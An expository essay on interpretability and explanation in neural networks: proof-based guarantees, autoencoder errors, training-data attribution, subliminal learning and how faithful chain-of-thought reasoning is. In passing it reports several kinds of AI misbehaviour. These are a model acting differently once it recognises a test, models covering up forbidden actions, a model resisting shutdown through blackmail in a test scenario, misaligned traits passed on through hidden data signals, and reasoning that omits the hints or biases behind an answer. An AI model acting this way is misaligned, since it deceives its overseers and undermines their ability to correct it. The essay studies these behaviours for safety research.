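The longest proof runs the network on every input. If each input is four numbers from 0 to 63, for example, that takes 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million. This proof gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. The shortest proof states that the accuracy is at least 0 percent, which is true of any network. Between these extremes, proofs that use more of the network's structure can be shorter for the same guarantee. But even among the best proofs, a shorter one gives a looser guarantee.

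The guarantee gets looser because a proof must allow for the worst case of everything the explanation omits. Suppose an explanation shows that the right answer leads by 3, but ignores 100 small influences that could each raise or lower the lead by up to 0.1. In the worst case, they subtract 10 from the lead, so the proof can't guarantee the answer. If the influences were independent and evenly spread over that range, their total would be within about 1.2 of zero 95 percent of the time, and the answer would almost always be right. Gross and colleagues found that such "structureless errors" compound, and named them as a key obstacle to short proofs.

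ARC considers proofs about large networks unworkable for this reason. Its alternative, a heuristic explanation, assumes that the omitted influences have no pattern until someone finds one. For the network that picks the largest number, this assumption gave an estimate much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. But the estimate could be badly wrong if the omitted influences all acted in the same direction on certain inputs, as a hidden mechanism might make them do.

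### When the remainder matters

Suppose a feature is active on one token in a million, accounts for half the variation in the activations when it is active, and triggers a harmful output. Missing it would raise an autoencoder's unexplained share by only about 0.00005 percentage points. Nobody would notice such a difference, and a sample of 247,000 activations like the one Engels and colleagues used would probably not include the feature.

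Errors also tend to concentrate on particular texts. Engels and colleagues found that larger autoencoders did poorly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled-letter request for malware. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. People trying to misuse a model often write unusual prompts like this one, so the average error on ordinary text may be a poor guide to the error in the cases that matter most for safety.

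When explaining a single output, researchers can at least look at the error for that output instead of the average error. Claims about every output need either a worst-case guarantee or an explanation that applies beyond the cases tested. With ARC's circuit, for example, someone who had checked only some of the inputs, and had always seen TRUE, could still find the 23-bit explanation, which implies that the remaining inputs also give TRUE.

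### Full or partial reverse engineering

Researchers disagree about whether reducing the remainder should be the goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind gave up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which they judged by reconstruction error and sparsity. They say this taught them little, because nobody knew what a lower but still substantial error allowed people to do. They learned more from testing them on specific tasks. For example, they expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly didn't. They now think all interpretability research, including attempts at full reverse engineering, should be judged by results on such tasks.

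The main example of a useful partial explanation concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests but had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. They did not need a full account of the model to learn that the original result was misleading. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could have been higher.

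One commenter on the DeepMind post objects that nobody can predict the uses of the most important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work this way. Nanda and colleagues allow research driven by curiosity, but recommend limiting the time spent on it and then testing its findings on a task.

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher giving a personal view, defends the more ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares full understanding to using a debugger, which shows what a program is doing at each step, and less ambitious methods to adding print statements and guessing from the results. He argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models if people know why it works. He accepts that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding, but thinks weaker tests can measure progress. His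 team trained models with few connections and explained behaviours about as complex as the indirect-object task with around six neurons and attention channels. By comparison, the indirect-object circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each. The comparison favours the new models because his team built them to be easy to interpret.

A commenter on Gao's essay replies that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because a perfect answer would have to rule out any hidden structure elsewhere that could make it wrong. This is a strong objection to certainty about a model, but a more detailed account could still be more reliable than a rough one. Another commenter warns against relying on partial signals, because if developers train a model to remove a warning sign, the model may learn to hide the sign and keep the behaviour.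 A deeper understanding might help developers correct the cause instead.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to work that could help safety within 18 months, and to research that describes models' thinking at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people want to know why. A partial explanation may be enough to investigate a known incident, because researchers can test a suspected cause by changing it. Gaps in the explanation are a more serious problem when researchers are looking for misbehaviour that nobody has seen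 yet, because the unexplained part could contain its cause.

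## Causes in the training data

Even if researchers could account for all of a network's activity, they would not know why training produced that network rather than another. In Salmon's terms, they would have a constitutive explanation of its behaviour, which describes the mechanism, but not an etiological one, which traces the causal history.

An account of the mechanism can be complete even if nobody knows the history. Suppose a programmer who had never seen the training data wrote down the same weights by hand. The two networks would give the same answers by the same mechanism, despite their unrelated histories. In Woodward's terms, the weights screen off the training data from the output, meaning that changing the data cannot change the answer to a prompt if the weights stay the same. The history still matters to a developer who wants the next model not to defer to professors.

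### Influence functions

The most direct way to measure an example's effect is to train the model again without it:

influence of z = f(model trained on all the data) − f(model trained without z)

Here z is a training example and f is whatever we want to explain, such as the log-probability of the answer B. Doing this for every example would take one training run each. Influence functions, a method from statistics, instead estimate how f would have changed if one example had counted slightly more. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The formula is

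I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where θ stands for the weights and L(z, θ) is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts z. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- ∇L(z, θ), with the minus sign, gives the direction in which training on z pushes the weights.
- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves in each direction. Its inverse shrinks the push in directions where the other examples hold the weights firmly in place.
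- ∇f(θ) converts the resulting change in the weights into a change in f.

Adding one more copy of z to N examples changes f by about I(z)/N.

A simple case is a model with a single weight θ, trained to be close to a list of numbers, with a loss of ½(θ − z)² on each number z. Training sets θ to the average of the numbers. If f is θ itself, H is 1 and I(z) is z − θ. For 100 numbers with an average of 5, the formula predicts that adding a 10 will raise the average by 0.05, and the true increase is 0.0495. For four numbers with the same average, it predicts that adding a 10 will raise the average by 1.25, and the true increase is 1. The estimate is more accurate when each example is a smaller part of the data.

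Applying the formula to large models requires several approximations. The formula assumes that training found a single best setting of the weights, but a large network has many equally good settings, and developers usually stop training before reaching one. Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced H with G + λI, where G is an approximation to H with no negative curvature, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. The result estimates something different, namely what would happen if the finished model were trained a little more on z while staying close to its present weights and outputs.

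The Hessian also has a row and a column for every weight, so for the largest model it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. An approximation called EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds each layer's table from two much smaller ones. The researchers considered only the weights in feed-forward blocks and searched only part of the training data. They checked their estimates against the changed question but not against retraining, and expected the estimates to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits.

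### How widely influence is spread

One test case was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential training text was a passage of fiction in which a ship's computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top texts, including one about Anglican bishops in the American colonies, only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing".

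No single training text had much influence on a reply. Grosse and colleagues report influence on a scale where 1 means that another copy of a text would multiply the reply's probability by about 2.7. Values above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight replies they plotted had a text above 1. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1 percent of texts carried between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the reply. The researchers suspect that these percentages understate the concentration, because they ignore negative influences that would cancel some of the positive ones. In a scan of 5 million texts, the top 1 percent is 50,000 texts, and even a list that long could leave out most of the influence, which is the same cut-off problem that arises inside the network.

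### Tests that retrain the model

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions did poorly on most of the tasks they tried. They attribute this to approximation errors, uncertainty about whether training had converged, and the definition of influence functions itself, since a model's weights can change without a corresponding change in its behaviour.

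Better calculation can solve part of the problem. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) works backwards through every step of training to calculate exactly how an output would respond if each training example counted slightly more or less. To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1 percent of the examples, retrained the model and compared its losses with their predictions. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the rank correlation between the two was 0.97, while two older methods did no better than guessing. The predictions were less accurate when 20 percent of the examples were removed, because the method assumes that each example's effect is proportional to the change in its weight and that the separate effects add up.

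This is strong evidence that researchers can predict the effects of small changes to fine-tuning data. It is weaker evidence about pre-training, which the Gemma test did not change. Explaining each output with this method also takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes a method intended to handle many outputs at once.

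Predicting the effect of random removals is also different from listing the examples behind an answer. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested such lists by fine-tuning a model on invented facts, so that they knew which documents had taught it each fact. When one document stated each fact, a method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90 percent of the time, and EK-FAC did so 70 percent. When 50 documents stated each fact, TRAK's top 50 included fewer than 10 percent of them, and EK-FAC's included 45 percent.

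The methods failed partly for technical reasons. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, but the methods average over every token in it. The usual loss also multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the model has learned the fact so well that p is 0.99, the most relevant token counts for a hundredth of what it otherwise would. Correcting both faults raised the share of the right documents that six methods found by between 35 and 72 percentage points.

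The researchers then used an existing set of factual questions, removed the training documents that each method ranked highest, and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by 46 percent at most. The documents on the best list were therefore causes of many correct answers, but the model could evidently get others right without them.

### Examples that can replace one another

A better ranking would not solve the problem of repeated facts. Suppose 50 documents state a fact, and a model needs at least five of them, no matter which, to learn it. Removing any one document changes nothing, so each has zero influence when tested alone. The model fails to learn the fact only if at least 46 documents are missing. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, every set of 46 is a minimal cause, and there are 230,300 such sets. Saying that the model needed any five of the 50 is much shorter and more useful than listing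 them.

Something similar happens with skills. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied the origins of induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, these heads make "B" more likely. To trace a head back to the training texts that shaped it, they restricted the influence formula to that head's weights and let f measure how well the head continues patterns. The most influential texts were highly repetitive, such as computer code, database entries and the nonsense string "AczgAczgAczg".

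When the researchers retrained small models without the most influential texts (at most 10 percent of the total), the heads formed later or more weakly. Removing the same number of random texts had almost no effect. But the heads eventually became about as strong as in the original models, and they kept developing even when the researchers ignored 95 percent of the texts during a critical period. The influential texts therefore help explain when the heads formed, but not why they formed at all. Similarly, the April rain in Halpern and Pearl's example caused the forest fire to happen in June, but did not cause the fire itself.

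### Random seeds and the order of training

Training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in a random order, so the same data can produce different models. Ilyas and Engstrom call this variation "unattributable to data". They avoid it by fixing the starting weights and the order, so they can estimate how one particular model would have turned out with different data. Other methods estimate the average over many training runs, which can give a different answer. *f-INE* (2025) found that three common methods gave inconsistent scores when the data were reshuffled.

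Comparing averages can also miss an effect. Suppose every model trained with a certain example gives an answer a probability of 0.5, while half the models trained without it give 0.1 and the other half 0.9. The average is 0.5 either way, though the example affects every model. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) found a milder case in a small curve-fitting task. Removing one example moved the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. They propose measuring influence by the change in the whole distribution of results.

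The history is even harder to trace when a model's behaviour during training affects which examples it sees next. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that changing one example can then change the later data. A calculation that keeps the recorded data fixed leaves out this part of the example's effect.

### Influence that is not visible in the content

A person reading a model's training data may be unable to recognise the examples that taught it to like owls. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded anything except properly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on 10,000 of the teacher's replies. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal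 in more than 60 percent of its answers, up from 12 percent before. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction did not produce this effect, which the researchers call subliminal learning.

Harmful behaviour spread in the same way. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for students of well-behaved teachers. The researchers had already removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

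The effect appeared only when teacher and student had the same or closely matched starting weights, and putting the numbers in the prompt instead of training on them did nothing. A theorem helps to explain this. If a teacher takes one small training step, and a student with the same starting weights then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, whatever the data, the student's step almost always also brings it closer to the teacher's goal. The influence therefore depends on how the numbers relate to the student's weights, and the same numbers could have no such effect on another model.

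Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. In the open models they tested, transmission was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transmission also depended on context. One student named the wolf 50 percent of the time when tested with the opening instructions from its training, but only 13 percent of the time without them, compared with 9 percent before training.

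These results are a good reason to doubt that subliminal learning is common in ordinary training, but the paper's title overstates them. OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so Nief and colleagues could not examine the models behind the clearest results. The theorem also does not assume LoRA, and a similar effect appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits that Cloud and colleagues tested.

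An influence function uses gradients and does not depend on what a text means, so in principle it could detect the numbers' effect. But it would return thousands of number sequences, from which a reader would learn little about owls. The useful explanation is that a model told to love owls wrote the numbers, and that the student started from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues therefore recommend that safety evaluations track where models and data come from.

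### Explaining a network by its recipe

Lillicrap and Kording recommend an explanation that consists of the architecture, objective and learning rule. It is short because it leaves out the training data, which they think nobody can communicate compactly. A person could go through every image and label in a training set and still not grasp the whole.

Adding the data, their order and the starting weights would make the recipe sufficient to produce the network, but the recipe would no longer be short. The same recipe would also produce both a model's deference to professors and its knowledge of maize and squash, so citing it would not show which ingredient caused either. To find out, someone would have to change an ingredient and retrain the model, or compare versions that differ in one training stage, as Yang and colleagues did.

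In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) want a science that can predict a model's properties from early signs in training, correct training that is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties people want. They say researchers can already routinely predict the loss this way, but not yet capabilities, biases or behaviour that matters for safety.

Such a science would need general statements about which kinds of data have which effects. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive use of attribution is to learn why certain examples mattered, since the examples that most influenced a model need not be the best ones to train it on next. In a small example from the work on induction heads, Chen, Luo and Pan had a language model extract patterns from the 2,000 most influential texts and write programs to generate new texts with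 the same patterns. Adding these texts to the training data of four small models raised their induction scores by about 10 to 16 percent over the period studied.

The explanation that repetitive text speeds up the formation of induction heads is therefore short, and it holds beyond the texts on the original list. The training objective helps explain why the heads form. Continuing repeated patterns improves next-token prediction in many kinds of text, so training reinforces this behaviour whatever the particular texts.

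## When a model's stated reasoning omits a cause

Most people who use a language model can't inspect its weights or training data. If they want to know why it gave an answer, they read the chain of thought it wrote first, or ask it to explain itself. Researchers can check these explanations by adding something to the prompt that influences the answer and seeing whether the model mentions it.

### The hint test

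Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to that option, and measure how often the chain of thought in those cases acknowledges the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. When the pattern led them to wrong answers, they justified those in detail too. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent.

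*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, applied the same test to two newer models trained to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. For a more worrying group of hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41 and 19 percent. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99 percent of the time, but in most of the test settings they acknowledged the hint less than 2 percent of the time.

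Anthropic later stopped relying on the test, saying that its newer models rarely followed such hints. But when researchers reran it in 2026 on ten Claude models and twenty others, every model followed some of them. Every model also acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap arose because models sometimes find the right answer unaided on a second attempt. Excluding the questions where this happened, the gap was 19 points. For the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models, the researchers could read only a summary of the reasoning. A hint missing from the summary may have been in the full reasoning, so these rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

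Many readers will look only at the final reply, even when the full reasoning is available. In tests of 12 open-weight models, Young searched both the reasoning and the final replies for words that acknowledge the hint. Such words appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6 percent of the replies.

The results also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 switched answers. A search for set phrases found acknowledgements in 74.4 percent of them. Adding a panel of language models to judge the remaining cases raised this to 82.6 percent, while a stricter judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found 69.7 percent. For hints that gave someone's opinion, the last two methods' results differed by 43 percentage points. The strict judge looked for signs that the model had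 relied on the hint, so a text that mentioned the opinion but gave other grounds for the answer could fail to count. For DeepSeek-R1 alone, the three methods gave 91.6, 94.8 and 74.8 percent, whereas Anthropic reported 39 percent and Chua and Evans reported 59 percent. The studies used different prompts as well as different judges, so no single figure measures how often this model acknowledges what influenced its answers.

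### The case against stated reasoning

Barez and colleagues argue that nobody should treat a chain of thought as an explanation unless other evidence supports it. They set out four requirements:

- Causal relevance: the stated steps make a difference to the answer.
- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the stated reasoning and not from something else.
- Completeness: the text discloses every critical cause.
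- Soundness: the reasoning meets suitable standards, such as those of logic.

They treat soundness less strictly, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. Their idea of completeness doesn't require a sentence for every internal step, so it is much weaker than Railton's ideal text, but they give no threshold for when a cause becomes critical.

They also distinguish several ways in which a chain of thought can fail:

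| What the model does | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Justifies an answer that a hint produced | Invents arithmetic that leads to 4 after a hint that the answer is 4 | Actively misleading |
| Corrects a mistake without saying so | Calculates a triangle's longest side as 16, then uses the right value, 13 | Partly useful |
| Uses a shortcut that it doesn't report | Adds 36 and 59 partly from stored sums, but describes carrying digits | Incomplete, but not false |

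The last verdict seems too lenient. If the model never carried any digits, its description contains a falsehood as well as an omission.

Barez and colleagues are concerned because many researchers rely on models' stated reasoning. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that mention chains of thought. GPT-4o judged that 217 of them had methods or safety arguments that would fail if the stated reasoning did not reflect the model's computation. The proportion was higher among medical papers, at 14 of 35.

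### Unfaithful or incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test treats an incomplete explanation as an unfaithful one. A transformer does many things in parallel, so any explanation a few sentences long must leave most of them out. An explanation that omits the hint might still describe other parts of the computation correctly.

They began by reproducing the usual result on three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, using three sets of science and general-knowledge questions. They tried three kinds of hint:

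- Professor: a sentence says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a particular option.
- Metadata: computer-readable tags in the prompt contain the answer.
- Black squares: a square marks the right option in four worked examples, and the suggested option in the question itself.

In every combination of model, questions and hint, the test labelled about 80 percent or more of the texts unfaithful. For the metadata and black-square hints, it labelled nearly all of them unfaithful.

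Zaman and Srivastava then applied two other metrics, Filler Tokens and FUR, to those texts. Filler Tokens replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the text contributed to it and counts as faithful. FUR retrains the model to unlearn one reasoning step at a time. A text counts as faithful if unlearning any one step changes the answer the model gives without a chain of thought.

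Many of the texts passed. With the black-squares hint, 58 of Llama-3.2-3B's 95 texts on one question set passed the Filler Tokens test. In every setting, at least half of this model's texts that FUR could test passed it. Gemma often did worse, and on one question set with the professor hint, none of its 83 texts passed either test.

The published version of the paper adds two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B. In some settings, the hint test labelled a smaller share of their texts unfaithful, with a low of 65 percent for Qwen. Up to 72 percent of Qwen's texts labelled unfaithful passed the Filler Tokens test with black squares, but almost none of Llama's did with metadata.

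Both metrics measure whether a text affected the answer, not whether it helps a reader understand the answer. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, a model was asked what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, it wrote that the path must be complete, and chose "closed". With a metadata hint, it wrote that the path must be unobstructed, and chose "open". Those words may well have led to the answer, in which case the text would pass Filler Tokens. But a reader would conclude that the model doesn't understand circuits, although it answered the same question correctly without the hint.

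A changed answer in the Filler Tokens test also doesn't prove that the stated reasons mattered, because replacing a chain of thought with dots removes computation as well as content. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems after producing meaningless tokens, apparently because each extra token allows more computation.

The objection is right that omitting a hint doesn't show that the rest of the stated reasoning is false. But it has less force against Barez and colleagues, who require an explanation to include only the critical causes. The test keeps only answers that switched to the hinted option, so apart from chance switches, the hint explains why the model chose that option rather than its original one. Leaving out this one cause, which would take a short sentence to mention, is therefore very different from leaving out thousands of minor influences.

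### What repeated sampling shows

If models omit hints because they compress their reasoning, Zaman and Srivastava argue, then some of a model's other attempts at the same question should mention the hint. They generated 128 replies to each hinted question and kept the n replies that switched to the hinted answer. If c of those acknowledge the hint, then

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts from n. The result is the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen texts acknowledges the hint. With the professor hint, Gemma's average was close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. The other two hints barely improved for most models, though Qwen's score rose with all three.

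However, this measure rises with k whenever only some of the texts acknowledge the hint. The table shows its value when all 128 replies switch.

| Texts that acknowledge the hint | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 128 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 128 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 8 of 128 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 64 of 128 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If 8 of 128 texts acknowledge the hint, faithful@16 is 0.67, because it measures the chance that at least one of 16 sampled texts acknowledges it. A reader who sees only one text has a 94 percent chance of getting one that doesn't.

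Gemma's score of 0.9 is also expected from its results on the original test. With the professor hint, 17 to 20 percent of its texts acknowledged the hint, depending on the set of questions. If each text had an independent 17 percent chance of doing so, faithful@16 would be about 0.95. The rising curve therefore adds little to the original test's findings.

Zaman and Srivastava consider the objection that their measure picks out lucky samples. They reply that if acknowledgement were a matter of luck, the scores for all three hints should have grown similarly. But the table shows that the scores could grow differently even then. If a model acknowledges one hint in 8 of 128 texts and another in 1 of 10,000, the first score will climb steeply and the second will look flat up to k = 32. A flat curve could mean that the model never acknowledges the hint, or only that it does so very rarely.

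The researchers suggest that the professor hint did better because models treat a person's recommendation as worth discussing. That is plausible, since a reply can agree or disagree with a professor but not with a row of black squares. If so, what a model mentions depends partly on what usually comes up in discussion, not only on what affected the answer. By the researchers' own reasoning, further sampling should not help if the text is truly unfaithful, so the flat curves are evidence of unfaithfulness for those two hints.

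Their abstract attributes much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight limits on length, but the experiment varied the number of texts, not their maximum length. Anthropic's tests provide evidence against this explanation, since chains of thought that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average than those that acknowledged it.

The language model that judged the texts is another source of doubt. In a check against 100 human judgements, only 36 percent of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31 percent of the real ones. It wrongly reported an acknowledgement in 11 percent of the texts that had none. At that rate, faithful@16 would exceed 0.8 even for a model that never acknowledged anything. The flat curves show that the judge made this mistake less often than that with the other two hints, but it may have made it that often with the professor hint, because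 a text can name the professor without relying on the suggestion. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the Filler Tokens and FUR tests using only texts with no hint words, and the results hardly changed, but that check doesn't cover faithful@k.

Repeated sampling can still help someone who reads all the replies. If one reply in sixteen mentions the professor, the reader has a possible cause to test, and can delete the sentence about the professor from the prompt and see whether the answer changes.

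### Whether the hint acts through the text

A hint could change an answer directly, with the chain of thought added as a justification. Or it could change the chain of thought, which then changes the answer. Zaman and Srivastava separate these routes by combining prompts and texts from different runs. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer, and let the old and new texts be the chains of thought that the model wrote without and with the hint. Then

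direct effect = average of [p(hint, old text) − p(no hint, old text)]

indirect effect = average of [p(no hint, new text) − p(no hint, old text)]

Suppose p has these values, which are invented:

| | Old text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.30 | 0.85 |

The direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.50. The total effect is 0.75, and the remaining 0.05 appears only when the hint and the new text occur together.

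For the three small models, texts that never mentioned the professor had an indirect effect above zero on every set of questions. That effect was sometimes larger than the direct effect and sometimes smaller. The direct effect was generally larger with metadata, which states the answer outright, while the indirect effect was generally larger with black squares. For Qwen, however, the indirect effect with metadata was negative, so the new text lowered the probability of the hinted answer.

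This is good evidence that many of these texts are more than justifications added afterwards. *Faithfulness as Information Flow (2026)* defines faithful reasoning as reasoning in which the prompt influences the answer through the chain of thought, so a large indirect effect is a sign of faithfulness. But it may also make the hint's influence harder for a reader to notice. If the hint shaped the argument and the argument then produced the answer, the reader sees a real cause of the answer without learning that the hint shaped it. When the effect is direct, the text may still argue for the original answer, and the reader could notice that the conclusion doesn't follow.

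### Small pushes at every step

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how a hint can shape a model's reasoning without appearing in it. They used a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, and 40 questions on which a hint raised the chance of a wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first sentence into a prompt without the hint, let the model continue 100 times, and recorded the answers. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

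The more sentences Macar and colleagues copied, the more often the model reached the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual. No single sentence accounted for most of it, and the model didn't immediately reject the copied reasoning when the hint was gone. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30 percent less often when the prompt contained a hint. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning".

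An invented example shows how small influences could add up. Suppose a chain of thought involves 20 choices about which fact to recall or which doubt to pursue, and the model answers B if at least 11 of them favour B. If each choice has a 50 percent chance of favouring B, the model answers B about 41 percent of the time. If a hint raises that chance to 60 percent, the model answers B about 76 percent of the time, even though none of the individual choices would look odd.

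Some rise was bound to occur because the last sentences of a chain of thought often state or imply the answer. But the rise was spread over the whole text, which is better evidence of nudging. The researchers also chose questions and texts in which the hint had influenced the answer without being mentioned, so the results don't show how often models reason this way.

Nudging supports part of Zaman and Srivastava's case, because each sentence in a nudged chain of thought may accurately reflect a step the model took. The omission matters because the chain of thought can still stress supporting considerations and play down opposing ones, even if every sentence in it is true. *From Hallucination to Scheming (2026)* lists this kind of argument separately from fabrication and omission.

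A model may omit a hint from its reasoning without intending to hide it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that helps with memory and planning. A model that uses it this way has no particular need to write down a hint it can use directly. This may explain the omission, but a reader who takes the scratchpad for a full account will still wrongly conclude that the hint had no effect.

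A model's stated reasoning can also mention a factor that had little influence on its decision, which would mislead anyone who took that factor as the cause. Macar and colleagues also studied a test scenario in which models blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Removing sentences about self-preservation from the chain of thought, and preventing the model from writing them again, had almost no effect on its decision. Removing sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect.

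### Which omissions mislead

An omission misleads if the reader, without the missing cause, makes a worse prediction or judgement than they would have made with it. For example, suppose someone has to estimate the chance that QwQ would still have answered B without the professor's sentence. These estimates are invented:

| What the reader has seen | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| The prompt and the answer | 60% |
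| The same, with reasoning about maize and squash | 90% |
| The same, with the reasoning and a statement that the professor's opinion decided the answer | 10% |

The model actually chose A without that sentence, so its stated reasoning left the reader worse off than no explanation would have. An explanation that left out the attention heads that carried the opinion would not change this estimate, but an engineer who wanted to remove the effect would need to know about them.

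Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this kind of effect on a large scale. They asked 18 models to answer yes-or-no questions about, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain their answers. Five other language models then predicted what each model would answer if one or two details changed, with and without the explanation. The measure is

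gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30 percent of the possible improvement. The actual gains on this measure ranged from 11 to 37 percent. The models' own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer. Chains of thought led to the same conclusion as explanations written for users.

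These explanations were far from complete, but on average they were useful. Still, between 5 and 15 percent of them, depending on the model, left all five predictors with the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Its explanation had not mentioned gender, the factor that reversed the decision, and the principle it gave wrongly implied that it would continue straight again.

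In predictions of income, changes to a person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely. Changes to sex, race or age made little difference, so such failures weren't mainly about sensitive subjects. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models struggle to describe how they use the details most relevant to a task. Their predictors were language models, so people might be misled more or less often.

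An omitted cause can also matter for judging whether a decision was fair. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates, using the same CV with names that suggested different ethnic backgrounds and genders. They note that models virtually never mention such biases in their reasoning. The names changed which considerations the model raised, and those considerations changed its decisions. Suppose a name lowers a candidate's chance of an interview from 46 to 42 percent. Knowing this would hardly help anyone predict a particular decision, but it would change most people's view of whether the decision was fair. If we judged explanations only by how well they help us predict decisions, we would treat this omission as minor.

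Omitted causes are harder to find when nobody planted them. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated system that looks for unexpected behaviour, proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt. For example, in 26 of 30 replies explaining a short program, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of random numbers the program produced. The program called its two inputs "max" and "min", although the number given as "max" wasn't the largest it could produce. When the system renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 replies.

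The researchers also tested whether three tools that read a model's activations could help another model predict the effects of such edits. None helped more than reading the conversation alone. The tools' descriptions often included both the relevant detail and the behaviour, but almost never a claim that one caused the other. Running the edits does establish causation, and costs roughly one to two dollars per investigation. But each investigation tests only 5 to 15 edits, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the explanations probably still miss important causes.
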